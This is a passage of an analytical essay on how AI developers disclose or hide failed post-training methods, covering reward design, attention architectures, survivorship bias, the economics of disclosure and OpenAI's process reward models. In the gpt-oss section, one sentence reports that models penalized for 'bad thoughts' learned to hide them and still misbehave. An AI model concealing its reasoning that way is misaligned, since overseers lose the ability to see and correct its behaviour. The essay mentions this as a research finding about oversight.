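| All or nothing, with standard GRPO | 31.6% | 30.5% |
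| Fraction of tests passed | 29.4% | 29.6% |
| Calibrated partial credit | 37.6% | 31.1% |
| All or nothing, in the new method's setup | 34.7% | 30.6% |
| Calibrated partial credit plus all or nothing | 40.4% | 33.1% |

Rewarding the simple fraction of tests passed again did slightly worse than all-or-nothing reward. Wang and colleagues attribute this to easy tests, which they define as those that over 80% of the model's programs passed. In 53% of their training problems, more than 90% of the tests were easy. The simplest way to raise the reward is therefore to pass more easy tests, which brings a program no closer to a full solution.

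Their calibrated version gives less weight to a test when many others have a similar pass rate. Suppose a problem has 18 tests that nearly every program passes and two that few do. If the reward is simply the fraction of tests passed, each test is worth 5% of it. With calibration, the 18 easy tests split one share and the two hard tests split an equal share, so each hard test counts nine times as much as an easy one. A further adjustment gives even more weight to hard tests.

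The combined reward beat standard GRPO by 8.8 points on the Codeforces problems, but not all of that gain came from partial credit. The new method's setup, which also gives less reward to solutions that need more attempts, accounts for 3.1 points without any partial credit. Calibrated partial credit added the other 5.8, which is still a large gain. Mistral's failed experiment was therefore evidence against the simple fraction, but not against partial credit in general.

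### MiniMax and cheaper attention

A case from model architecture shows how far readers can go beyond a developer's explanation. In full attention, a model relates each token to every earlier one, so doubling a text's length roughly quadruples the computation. Linear attention avoids this by keeping a fixed-size summary of the earlier text. MiniMax, the company that developed CISPO, combined the two in MiniMax-Text-01 but returned to full attention for M2, a 230-billion-parameter model released in October 2025.

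In *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, Sun, who led M2's pretraining, gives the reasons. In small experiments, the mixture had matched full attention on the standard benchmarks of the time, but at larger scale it was clearly worse at reasoning that combines several pieces of information. The team devised new measures of that weakness and improved the mixture until it seemed to catch up, but they didn't know whether the measures would stay reliable at a still larger scale or whether the mixture had other weaknesses.

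Software was another obstacle. Linear attention was more sensitive to low-precision arithmetic and still lacked good support for prefix caching, which saves work when many requests begin with the same text. Sun thought these problems could be solved and expected attention that uses less computation to become worthwhile as texts grew longer.

Sun also warns that, because the training data kept changing, "an experiment run on last month's data mix might yield the opposite conclusion" later. If so, even the developer that ran a test can't rely on the result for long, and an outsider with different data has even more reason for caution.

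MiniMax had also tried sliding-window attention, in which each token attends only to nearby tokens. The team converted part of a model pretrained with full attention to this method during further training, and performance fell noticeably as texts grew longer. Sun's explanation is that the model had learned early in pretraining to retrieve distant information and could hardly relearn this afterwards. The result is evidence against converting a pretrained model, but much weaker evidence against using sliding windows from the start. Sun recommends that anyone interested in the approach look at other companies' models.

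Accounts of the sliding-window experiments differ on how bad the results were. LMSYS's *No Free Lunch*, a post written with MiniMax's help, reports that every variant did extremely poorly on agent tasks and complex long texts. Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* gives more mixed figures from M2's later technical report. On two retrieval tests with texts of 32,000 tokens, the sliding-window and full-attention models both scored 99. At 128,000 tokens, full attention led 90 to 72 on one of those tests. But the sliding-window model did better on two agent evaluations. The two accounts may describe different variants, but the first alone gives too bleak a picture.

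Many readers took MiniMax's decision to mean that more efficient attention had no future. Scholak (2025) describes that reaction in *Trouble in LA LA Land* and argues that MiniMax had claimed only that the technology wasn't ready. Scholak led a team working on mixed attention and so had a stake in the question. The reading is careful, but it seems to confuse two experiments. It describes the linear-attention mixture as a conversion of a finished model, but in Sun's account it was the sliding-window version that was made that way.

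Within days, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi Linear, which uses full attention in about a quarter of its layers. By Scholak's account, it matched or beat full attention on reasoning tasks and generated very long texts up to six times as fast. Kimi Linear has 48 billion parameters, about a fifth as many as M2, so its results didn't directly contradict MiniMax's findings.

MiniMax later moved to sparse attention in M3. Sparse attention relates each token to only some of the earlier ones, and is a different method from the linear attention the company had dropped. DeepSeek made a similar move with V4. For a text of a million tokens, V4's compressed and sparse attention needs 27% of the computation per token that its predecessor needed. MiniMax may well have been right to use full attention in M2, but that decision depended on the tools and text lengths of 2025.

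### A correction that showed no gain

NeMo-RL's correction to the KL penalty is a smaller example. A developer withdrew it because they saw no gain, and the framework adopted it a year later. The correction changes the penalty's gradient, and according to Pan it became standard as part of a bug fix.

Frameworks estimate the penalty from sampled answers. The estimate can be right on average while its gradient is wrong, because changing the model also changes which answers it samples. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 80% and answer B 20%, while the reference copy gives each 50%. If we differentiate the form of the estimate that DeepSeek used for R1 without accounting for the change in sampling, the average gradient with respect to the log-odds of A is 0.30, while the true gradient is 0.22.

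Both gradients push the model in the same direction, and developers usually multiply the penalty by a small number (0.001 in R1's case), so an experiment could easily miss the difference. The NeMo-RL developer's test was a reasonable way to decide whether the option was worth keeping, but it couldn't show whether the original gradient was correct. Pan reports no new gain from the later reversal, so the reversal isn't evidence of better models.

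### Why developers drop methods

Developers drop methods for different reasons, and some of those reasons matter more to other developers than others.

| Reason | Example | What another developer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | NeMo-RL's KL correction | A large gain is unlikely in a similar setup, if the test could have detected one |
| Harm | Mistral's reward for the fraction of tests passed | That version may do harm wherever the same cause is present |
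| Cost | DeepSeek's PRM | What the method costs, if the developer gives figures, but not whether it is worth paying |
| Poor fit with the pipeline | MiniMax's linear attention, which lacked good software support | Little, unless their pipeline has the same limitation |
| Bad implementation | The charter stage in the larger Apertus model, which a tokenizer setting spoiled | Nothing about the method, though the bug is worth checking for |
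| Something better | Reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek passed over for training on R1's answers | Which method to prefer, if the better one is available to them |

A finding that a method does harm is most likely to apply elsewhere when someone has explained the harm and another team has also found it. The finding that it is harmful to reward a model for the fraction of tests it passes now roughly meets both conditions. A developer can check whether easy tests dominate its own data. If they don't, the finding may not apply.

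A better alternative helps other developers only if they can use it. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning and 72.6% when trained on R1's answers instead. This gives a team with access to a stronger model good reason to train on that model's answers first. A team trying to build the strongest model has no stronger model to copy, and DeepSeek's researchers thought that going further might still require larger-scale reinforcement learning.

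Bad implementation is the hardest reason to spot, because a developer that doesn't know about a bug will report that the method did harm or had no effect. Sometimes developers find the problem quickly. NeMo-RL's developers removed GSPO a day after adding it, then put it back four days later with fixes to its tests. The Apertus team found its tokenizer problem only after release, and a team that had moved on to other work might never have found it.

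If a developer drops a method without giving a reason, that is weak evidence against the method. Suppose, as before, that one new method in five is better than the established one. Suppose also that a developer drops 90% of the methods it tries that are no better, and 60% of the better ones because of cost, bugs or poor fit. If it drops a particular method, the chance that the method is better falls from 20% to about 14%. Now suppose the developer also reports a careful test in which the method did harm, and that such a report is ten times as likely for a method that is no better as for one that is. The chance then falls to about 2%.

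## How much of the record is missing?

Developers can drop a method without announcing it, so outsiders learn only about the failures that developers choose to describe. Reports of success are selected too, because a developer that tests a method and sees no gain usually has nothing to announce. Judging methods from these reports alone risks survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions from cases that passed a selection while ignoring those that did not. Correcting for it requires some knowledge of the missing cases, and little is available for training methods.

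### Lost planes and file drawers

The best-known example of survivorship bias comes from Abraham Wald, a mathematician who studied damage to military aircraft during the Second World War. *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980), a reprint of memoranda from about 1943, shows how to estimate the vulnerability of each part of a plane when only the planes that returned can be inspected.

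In one hypothetical example, 400 planes set out and 359 return. Of those, 240 have no hits, 68 have one, 29 have two, 12 have three and 10 have four. Wald assumed that enemy fire brought down all 41 missing planes, so together with the 119 that returned with hits, 160 planes were hit at least once. If a plane survives each hit with probability q, the 68 planes with one hit are the survivors of 68/q planes, the 29 with two hits are the survivors of 29/q², and so on. These groups add up to 160 when q is about 0.85, so a hit brings down a plane about 15% of the time.

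The location of the hits shows which parts are most vulnerable. The engines make up 27% of the plane's surface but have only 19% of the hits on returning planes. If gunfire lands evenly, some planes with engine hits must be missing. The chance of surviving a hit anywhere on the plane is 0.85, so the chance of surviving an engine hit is 0.193/0.269 × 0.85, or 61%. The other 39% of engine hits bring down the plane, compared with only 5% of hits to the fuselage, which has more than its share of the hits on returning planes.

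Casselman points out in *The Legend of Abraham Wald* that Wald's memoranda contain no advice about armour. In the popular version of the story, the military wants to armour the parts with the most holes, and Wald tells them to armour the parts with the fewest. A postscript quotes W. Allen Wallis, who worked in Wald's research group, as saying that the military had indeed been inclined to protect the parts with the most hits.

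Wald's method depends on knowing how many planes set out and where hits fall on all planes, including the lost ones. Without the second, the damage can be impossible to interpret. If every hit on the returning planes is in one area, perhaps the enemy never hits the rest of the plane, or perhaps every hit there is fatal. Similarly, if no released model uses a training method, either nobody has tried it or everyone who tried it dropped it.

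In research, the missing part of the record is the unpublished studies. *The "file drawer problem" and tolerance for null results* (Rosenthal, 1979) describes the worst case. Researchers often call a result positive if chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time. If they studied only treatments that do nothing, about 5% of their studies would still come out positive. Journals could publish only those, while the other 95% stayed in file drawers.

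### Twenty developers and three reports

The same thing can happen with training methods, even if every developer is honest. Suppose, for illustration, that twenty developers test a method that has no effect. Each measures the change in a benchmark score, with noise that has a standard deviation of 2 points. They adopt and report the method only if they measure a gain above 2 points. About 16% of them, or about three developers, will do so by luck, and their reported gains will average about 3 points. The other seventeen report nothing, so a reader sees only three separate teams that each found a sizeable improvement.

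The size of the reported gains gives little warning, because it hardly changes when the method really works.

| True gain | Developers out of 20 that report it | Average gain they report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 3 | 3.1 points |
| 1 point | 6 | 3.3 points |
| 2 points | 10 | 3.6 points |
| 4 points | 17 | 4.6 points |

The number of reports is far more informative, but only to someone who knows how many developers tried the method, and nobody publishes that number. Suppose a reader has seen three reports and wants to know whether the true gain is 2 points or zero. If six developers tried the method, three reports are about seven times as likely with a true gain of 2 points as with no gain. If twenty tried it, three reports are more than 200 times as likely with no gain as with a gain of 2 points.

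Rosenthal also proposed ways to calculate how many hidden null results it would take to make a finding no longer statistically significant. One approach expresses each result in standard deviations, adds them up and divides by the square root of the number of tests. The three reported gains add up to about 4.58, which gives a combined score of 2.6, well above the usual threshold of 1.64. Five unreported tests that averaged zero would bring the score down to 1.62, just below the threshold. The example has seventeen unreported tests. Fewer than five would be enough, because the luckiest tests were reported and the rest average slightly below zero.

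If each developer ran its test four times and averaged the results, testing would cost four times as much, but the noise would fall to 1 point and only about 2% of tests would pass by luck. Twenty developers would then produce at least one false report less than half the time.

### Why unreliable methods can look good

Hidden failures can also make a risky method look better than a safe one. Denrell (2003), in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, argued that managers see too few failures because they learn mostly from companies that survived. A risky practice produces more extreme results, both good and bad. If the companies it ruined are left out, the practice can seem to improve performance even when it has no effect on average.

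Suppose that 100 developers try a steady training method and 100 try an erratic one. Neither method changes scores on average, but the true effect varies between pipelines, with a standard deviation of 2 points for the steady method and 4 for the erratic one. Developers keep a method only if it raises their scores by more than 2 points. About 16 keep the steady method, with an average gain of 3.1 points, and about 31 keep the erratic one, with an average gain of 4.6. Anyone who looked only at adopters would conclude that the erratic method was more popular and more effective. On average, a new user would gain nothing from either method, and the erratic one is seven times as likely to lower their scores by more than 4 points.

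Developers' reports could make reinforcement learning algorithms that sometimes collapse look better than they are. A developer can release a strong model and credit the algorithm only if the training run held up.

Krakovsky (2004), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that Denrell had the idea at a seminar on entrepreneurs who had started several companies. The speaker praised their persistence and talent for winning support from sceptics. Denrell thought people would need the same qualities to fail spectacularly, since a bad project loses more money when its founder refuses to give up and persuades others to invest.

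Denrell's simplest example is that all successful executives brush their teeth, which doesn't explain their success. Similarly, developers use supervised fine-tuning in training most weak assistants as well as most strong ones.

### How many failures are on record

Pan provides the most direct count of reported failures, having checked 13 reports on large models for 13 widely available methods, or 169 combinations of a report and a method. In 11 of them, the developer states that it used the method. In four it used a variant under another name, and in two the report is the source of the method. Only two, the MiniMax and Ring-1T cases, record a method that the developer tried and did not keep, and the other 150 are blank.

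A blank can mean that the developer never tried the method, used it without saying so, or tried it and dropped it without reporting that. Sometimes the developer could not have tried it, since 12 of the 13 methods first appeared after DeepSeek published its R1 report in January 2025.

Two is also too low a count of the failures in these reports, because Pan looked only for those 13 methods. DeepSeek's R1 report describes its failures with process reward models and tree search, but its row is blank because neither technique is on the list. The KL penalty, which four of the reports describe removing, isn't on the list either. A method had to be in at least three frameworks to be listed, so one that many developers tried and dropped is unlikely to appear. Pan also included only reports that mention reinforcement learning in the title or abstract, which left out some large models, such as Qwen3.

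Rejections by the maintainers of training frameworks should be easier to find, but Pan found few of those either. Of the 1,561 general methods that never reached a framework, just 12 had a proposal that maintainers turned down or sent elsewhere. About 96% of the methods had no thread citing them. Searching for the methods' names, to catch discussions without a link or full title, lowered that only to 95%.

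Even the 12 refusals contain little evidence about whether the methods work. Maintainers cited weak demand or the burden of maintaining the code in ten of them, and the quality of the evidence in only two. Other proposals got no answer. Contributors submitted code for some of the methods in 28 pull requests, which are formal proposals to change a framework's code. Of these, 17 were still open after a median of 196 days, and 13 of those had no reply from anyone who had previously merged code into the framework.

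Users could fill some of the gap by reporting methods that failed for them, but they rarely do. Pan searched 7,075 threads opened since January 2025 and found 48 in which users reported a training failure. In 23 of those, they named no cause. More new methods are designed to fix sparse reward, where the model succeeds too rarely to learn much, than any other failure. There are 218 such methods, but no one reported sparse reward in the 48 threads. Pan read only titles and opening posts, so the count probably misses some reports further down a thread.

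The 1,500 or so methods without a thread did not necessarily fail. Perhaps nobody except their authors ever tried most of them. Developers also discuss methods in private chats and internal repositories, which Pan could not search. A company could have tested a hundred of these methods on a large model and dropped every one without changing Pan's counts. The counts show that the public record of failures is very small, but not how many failures it leaves out.

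### Comparisons from research publishing

Psychology has come closer to measuring the gap. Some journals now publish registered reports, which they accept or reject based on the study's plan, before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 of these with a random sample of 152 standard papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the standard papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

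If 100 standard studies succeeded as often as the registered reports did, 44 would succeed and 56 would fail. For 96% of the published results to be positive, researchers who published every success would have to leave out about 54 of the failures. The real number is probably smaller, because researchers may choose registered reports for riskier hypotheses, and some failures turn into successes when researchers try several analyses and report the best one. Scheel and colleagues think it plausible that registered reports have fewer positive results partly because they have less publication bias, fewer false positives, or both.

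A study of machine learning research is a closer comparison for training methods. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed research that uses neural networks to solve the equations of fluid flow, which researchers hope will be faster than using standard numerical solvers. Of 82 articles that compared the two, 76 claimed that machine learning outperformed the standard solvers, but 60 of those 76 (79%) used a weak baseline.

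Some of the articles compared a fast, rough neural network with a slow, precise solver, which is unfair because the standard solver can also run faster when it is less precise. Others compared the network with an inefficient solver when much better ones existed. McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard solver won seven. In one of the other three, machine learning's advantage shrank from a thousandfold to sevenfold. The λ setting in Tülu 3 may have weakened its comparison of PPO with DPO in a similar way.

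McGreivy and Hakim also checked how often researchers report unfavorable results. They took a random sample of 60 articles about physics-informed neural networks, a popular technique that specialists know to be slower than standard solvers on this kind of problem. Only 8% of the articles compared the technique's speed with a standard solver's in the abstract, and only 12% did so anywhere. Among the 76 articles that claimed an advantage, 80% mentioned it in the abstract. McGreivy and Hakim describe this as evidence of biased reporting, not proof, and their review covers only one field, but it is hard to think of an innocent reason for such a large difference.

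Much of the selection happens before researchers submit anything to a journal. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a study by Franco and colleagues, who found that researchers never wrote up about two-thirds of the null results from a set of publicly funded experiments. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) reports that, in the same study, researchers were 60 percentage points more likely to write up a strong result than a null one, and strong results were 40 points more likely to be published. AI developers usually publish their own technical reports, so they do nearly all the selection themselves.

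These percentages don't apply directly to post-training. A developer can mention a failure in one sentence of a long report, which takes far less work than writing a paper about it. But unlike most psychologists, developers also have commercial secrets to protect.

### Why developers keep quiet, and why some don't

Developers seldom explain why they leave failures out, so outsiders have to infer their reasons. Some probably resemble those of academic researchers. *Reproducibility* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) notes that journals reject negative results, which take time to write up and attract few citations, and that funders prefer good news. A company can ignore the journals, but its researchers' time is expensive, and writing up a failed experiment takes them away from the next model.

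Lee adds competitive risk and intellectual property to the list of obstacles. A company that reports a failed method spares its rivals the expense of testing it themselves, which can be large. Khatri and colleagues, for example, trained each variant of their recipe for 16,000 GPU-hours. Keeping a failure secret is most valuable while competitors are still pursuing the same idea. Companies may therefore be least willing to share the failures that would help other developers most.

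Many tests are also too small to support a public claim. A team that tries a method for two days with default settings may learn enough to move on, but not enough to write that the method doesn't work. If the team published that claim, the method's inventors could fairly reply that it had used the wrong settings. Staying silent avoids that argument, and the embarrassment if a bug turns out to have caused the poor result.

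Some developers report failures anyway. Researchers want credit for their work, so a company that lets them publish, including about their failures, may recruit them more easily. Admitting failures can also improve a developer's reputation, because readers have more reason to trust a report that includes bad news. Openness is a main goal of public-interest projects such as the Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 3 and the Swiss consortium's Apertus, and they have less to lose if a competitor benefits from what they publish.

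Users' questions can prompt an explanation too. People asked why MiniMax's M2 had gone back to full attention, and the company had also accidentally released code from a failed experiment. A developer may also describe a failure to make the case for a replacement, as MiniMax did for CISPO and the Ring-1T team did for its masking method. If a developer briefly tests a method, drops it long before release and has no new method of its own to promote, it has little reason to mention the test, and users have nothing to ask about.

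## What can a developer's silence show?

If a report doesn't mention a method, the developer may never have tried it, may have dropped it, or may be keeping it secret. The developer may also have used it and thought it too minor to mention.

These gaps can differ widely, even among the four of 13 reports on large models in Pan's survey that mention none of the 13 methods Pan looked for. Two, on DeepSeek-R1 and Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron, came out before most of the methods existed. The third is on Kimi K2, for which Moonshot kept the training objective from its previous model, so it probably didn't use any method that would have replaced that objective. The fourth, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), describes two reasoning models with downloadable weights, but gives so little detail about training that OpenAI could have used several of the methods or none.

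### When silence counts as evidence

Historians call it an "argument from silence" when someone infers that an event didn't happen because a source doesn't mention it. The inference is strong only if the author would probably have mentioned the event if it had happened, and people easily overestimate that probability. Pliny the Younger witnessed the eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 and described it in two letters to the historian Tacitus, but neither letter mentions the destruction of Pompeii. Tacitus had asked how Pliny's uncle died, and Pliny wrote mostly about his family.

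A developer's silence about a training method is weak evidence that it doesn't use the method, unless developers usually disclose the methods they use. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 40% chance that a developer uses a certain method, so that 40 out of 100 such developers would use it. If developers disclose 10% of the methods they use, four of the 40 mention it and 36 don't. The 60 developers that don't use it are also silent, so 36 of the 96 silent developers use it, or 37.5%, which is only slightly below the reader's original estimate. If developers disclose 90% of the methods they use, only four of the 40 users stay silent, and the chance that a silent developer uses the method falls to 4 in 64, or about 6%.

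| Share of its methods that the developer discloses | Chance that it uses the method, if it is silent |
|---|---|
| 10% | 37.5% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 80% | 12% |
| 90% | 6% |
| 99% | 0.7% |

If a developer using a method would say so with probability d, then by Bayes' rule, silence multiplies the odds that the developer uses it by 1 − d. Silence lowers a 40% estimate of use to below 10% only if d is more than five in six.

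The philosopher Elliott Sober made a similar point in *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009). He argued that the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is strictly false, though the evidence that absence provides is often negligible. If finding a fossil midway between two species would be evidence that they share an ancestor, then failing to find one is evidence against it. But it may be extremely weak evidence, because few animals leave fossils.

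How much silence about a method shows depends on how likely the developer would be to disclose that method if it used it, and the developer's general openness can be a poor guide to this. A developer might describe 90% of its routine methods but only 20% of those that give it an advantage over competitors. Silence about a method that gives it an advantage would then lower a 40% estimate that the developer used it to only about 35%, however detailed the rest of the report. Silence about minor methods is also weak evidence, because developers don't list every setting. Silence is probably most informative about methods that are important enough to mention but too well known to be worth hiding.

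If a report covers similar choices, its silence about a method is some evidence that the developers didn't use it. The developers of LongCat-Flash-Thinking, a 560-billion-parameter model, state that they used three of the methods on Pan's list and describe variants of two more. If they had also used another well-known method from the list, they would probably have said so. The gpt-oss report names none of the 13 methods, so a reader learns almost nothing from its omission of any particular one.

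Silence from several developers can be stronger evidence that a method is not in use than silence from one. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 40% chance that all ten leading developers use a method, and a 60% chance that none do. If each user has a 10% chance of disclosing it, the chance that all ten stay silent is 0.9^10, or 35%. Silence from all ten then lowers the reader's estimate that they use the method from 40% to about 19%. This assumes that the developers decide independently whether to disclose. If they all keep quiet because the method is commercially valuable, silence from all ten is little more informative than silence from one.

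So far, silence has only lowered the probability that a developer uses a method. It can raise that probability if developers that don't use the method tend to say so. Suppose 5% of users mention the method, while 30% of non-users publicly deny using it. Silence then raises an estimated 40% chance of use to 47.5%. People often reason this way when someone fails to deny an unflattering claim. Madsen and Yousefi, who model such cases, suggest that a source's silence often reflects a conflict between its motives. A developer might want to correct a false rumour about its training, for example, but also want competitors to keep guessing. If it never comments on rumours, its failure to deny one is not evidence for or against that rumour.

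### Is silence bad news?

Economists have a theory in which silence reveals much more. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that if a seller knows the quality of its product and can prove it at no cost but says nothing, buyers should assume the quality is the lowest possible.

Suppose the quality of a product is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and buyers pay what they expect it to be worth. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would pay 50. Sellers whose products are above 50 would then earn more by proving it. Only sellers below 50 would stay silent, so buyers would pay them 25. That gives sellers above 25 a reason to speak, which lowers the average again. This repeats until only the sellers with the worst products are silent.

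Applied to training methods, the theory suggests that a developer with a good ablation would publish it, so a developer that publishes none must have had bad results. But this fails if disclosure is costly, as Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983. Suppose that proving quality costs a seller 10. Then only sellers with a quality above 20 disclose it, and buyers pay the silent sellers 10, which is their average quality. A seller with a quality of 15 stays silent because disclosure would leave it with only 5. If disclosure costs 30, everyone below 60 stays silent, and buyers can no longer tell a poor product from a fairly good one.

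The cost of disclosure in Verrecchia's model can come from helping competitors, which is also the main cost of describing a training method. His model treats this cost as fixed, but for a training method it probably rises with the method's advantage, since a rival gains more from copying a better method. Developers may therefore stay silent about their best results as well as their worst.

Ronald Dye (1985) pointed out that the result can also fail when outsiders don't know whether a firm has any information to disclose. Suppose half of all sellers have never tested their product and so can't prove anything. With qualities spread from 0 to 100 as before, sellers who know that their quality is below about 41 can stay silent and pass for sellers who never tested. Many developers are like the sellers who never tested, because they have never carefully compared the methods they use, so their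 silence about an ablation may mean only that they didn't run one.

Both exceptions apply to OpenAI. When it announced its first reasoning model, o1, in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), it gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the model's chain of thought, the working that o1 writes before answering. When a company says it withholds technical information from competitors, outsiders have little reason to interpret its silence as a sign of failure.

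### OpenAI and process reward models

OpenAI published research on process reward models (PRMs) before it released its reasoning models, and many readers have used that research to infer what the company later did not disclose.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024; conference version of research that appeared in 2023) compared a PRM with a reward model trained only on whether the final answer was right. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems as correct, incorrect or unclear. The PRM learned to estimate the probability that each step was correct, and the researchers multiplied these probabilities to score a solution. A ten-step solution with a probability of 99% at every step scores about 90%. If one step drops to 30%, the score falls to about 27%.

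To test the reward models, Lightman and colleagues generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems and had each model pick one per problem. The process-based model's choice was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the outcome-based model and 69.6% for majority voting. The two reward models had different training data, so the researchers also compared smaller models trained on identical data, and the process-based model again did better. An earlier study they cite had found little difference between process and outcome supervision on school mathematics.

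When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it credited "large-scale reinforcement learning" but did not describe the reward, so others had to guess what it was. Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*, published soon after the release, proposed that OpenAI had rewarded each step of reasoning, and cited the 2023 research as the best example of how to do this. It also suggested that o1 generated several candidates for each step and rated them as it went.

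Before the end of the year, Interconnects also published the opposite case. *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* argued that OpenAI could have built o1 with rewards for final outcomes and no step-by-step rewards or explicit search. OpenAI had published a chart in which o1's accuracy rose with the computation it spent on an answer, which seemed to show a search that OpenAI could make wider or deeper. The article explains that sampling many answers to each problem, grouping them by length and plotting each group's accuracy could produce such a chart without search. The author still thought that OpenAI might have used step-by-step rewards to create early training examples, but did not expect it to have used them at scale.

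OpenAI had disclosed little in between that could settle the matter. The same announcement and silence supported both accounts, which suggests that each came mostly from its author's assumptions.

Other writers separated guesses from facts less carefully. *A Systematic Assessment of OpenAI o1-Preview for Higher Order Thinking in Education* (2024) hypothesizes that OpenAI trained o1 with PPO and rewarded each reasoning step, but then treats this as fact when it credits "this training approach" with helping o1 generalize to complex tasks. The news article *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* notes that OpenAI hasn't disclosed details of o1's training, yet a few sentences later it states that reinforcement learning rewarded the models for producing desired reasoning steps. In 2026, Roitman's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* still reports a belief that OpenAI uses PRMs, based on its published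 research and the o1 system card, but acknowledges that OpenAI hasn't disclosed the recipe.

OpenAI's 2023 research supports this belief less than it appears to. Lightman and colleagues used the PRM to choose among finished solutions. They deliberately did not use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote those solutions, though they called doing so "a natural next step". DeepSeek also found PRMs good at ranking answers, but decided against using them in reinforcement learning. A developer could accept all of OpenAI's results and still train a reasoning model without a PRM.

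OpenAI's announcement does show that it used some kind of learned scorer with o1. On AIME 2024, o1 solved 74% of problems with one attempt each, 83% with majority voting over 64 attempts, and 93% with a "learned scoring function" ranking 1,000 attempts. Lightman and colleagues had tested a similar method of ranking attempts. But OpenAI doesn't say whether the function scored steps or whole answers, and it describes using the function only to select answers, not to train the model.

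The success of o1 doesn't show that it needed a PRM either. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), in a later update, notes that DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K1.5 performed comparably to o1, and that their published methods both scale up reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained R1 without a PRM. If a developer can reach that level with or without a PRM, o1's performance doesn't indicate whether OpenAI used one.

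The most direct evidence comes from outside the training section of the gpt-oss report. In a later section on made-up content in chains of thought, OpenAI writes that it decided not to put "any direct optimization pressure" on the chain of thought of either model. Its earlier research had found that models penalized for "bad thoughts" could learn to hide them and still misbehave. A PRM that scored the steps in a model's chain of thought during training would apply direct pressure. So OpenAI probably did not train the gpt-oss models with one, unless by "direct optimization pressure" it meant only pressure to make the thoughts look acceptable.

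The implications for other OpenAI models are less clear. The company writes that it trained gpt-oss with "similar CoT RL techniques as OpenAI o3", the successor to o1, which is some evidence that o3 was not trained with a PRM either. But similar techniques can differ in whether they use a PRM, and OpenAI made its statement only about the two open-weight models. For o1, it wrote that it could not train policy compliance or user preferences onto the chain of thought. A reward for correct mathematical steps is neither of those, so the o1 statement does not rule out a PRM.

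On this evidence, OpenAI very likely experimented with PRMs beyond what it published, may or may not have used one to train o1, and probably did not use one to train gpt-oss. The silence itself is almost no evidence for any of these conclusions, and was useful mainly as a reason to search the rest of the gpt-oss report. Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence*, defends a similar use of missing evidence in the study of the Earth's distant past. Researchers in that field often don't expect to find evidence even if a hypothesis is true, but Brewer argues that they can still appeal to the absence of evidence because doing so helps them investigate related hypotheses.

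The guess about o1 may have influenced what other people built. According to *Bridging Reasoning to Learning* (2025), researchers had often preferred verifiers based on PRMs, "especially after the success of the o1 model". Some may have had better reasons, including the results that Lightman and colleagues published. But anyone who chose a PRM because o1 supposedly used one was following a choice that OpenAI had never reported making and may not have made.

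### How much developers disclose

Outsiders would find silence easier to interpret if they knew how much each developer usually discloses. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project led by researchers at Stanford, comes closest to measuring this by scoring companies on 100 indicators. In the December 2025 edition, the average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers had changed the indicators and the set of companies, so the fall is not due only to companies becoming more secretive.

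Many of the indicators behind these scores concern subjects other than training methods, such as data, computing power and the effects of a model after release, so the scores don't show how often companies disclose their training methods. A company could score well on those other subjects and still keep its reinforcement learning algorithm secret. A reader could use a score of 95 or 14 to form a first guess about a company's openness, then check what its report discloses about comparable methods.

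Outside scrutiny can lead a developer to disclose more. DeepSeek submitted its R1 work to peer review at *Nature*, a step that Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* calls rare for an AI company. Subbarao Kambhampati, one of the reviewers, said that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand". Reviewers can ask about gaps that readers can only guess about, but the published version still contains no scores for DeepSeek's failed attempts with PRMs.

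European regulators can now ask developers for more information than the public sees. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that follow the code have to fill in a model documentation form with a general description of the main training stages, the methods and techniques, and the key design choices, and explain how and why they made those choices.

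Developers don't have to publish these answers, and the code only encourages them to consider making some of the documentation public. The European Commission's AI Office and national authorities can request the information about training methods but must treat it as confidential. Companies that build products on a model get less information, and it doesn't have to cover the training methods.

A developer can therefore meet all its documentation duties without telling outsiders anything more than before. The form also covers the model the developer built, not every experiment along the way. A developer explaining a design choice might mention the alternatives it rejected, but it could easily leave them out of a general description.

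### Code, interviews and court filings

When developers don't describe their methods, code is the most precise clue outsiders have, but it often doesn't show which methods the developers used. Four of the 13 reports in Pan's survey name one of the seven open-source frameworks as their training system. Z.ai, for example, trained GLM-4.5 with slime, which now offers clip-higher. The GLM-4.5 report doesn't mention clip-higher, and the framework's code can't show whether the team switched it on. The run's settings would show that, but developers publish settings less often than code. The code that OpenAI released with gpt-oss helps people use the models' chat format and tools, not reproduce their training.

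Employees know what their company did, but they choose their words carefully in public. Lightman, lead author on the PRM research, appeared in Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, whose title lists him as a member of the o1 team. His membership makes it more likely that the team considered a PRM, but it is much weaker evidence that they kept one, since researchers who know a method well are also the best placed to discover its limits.

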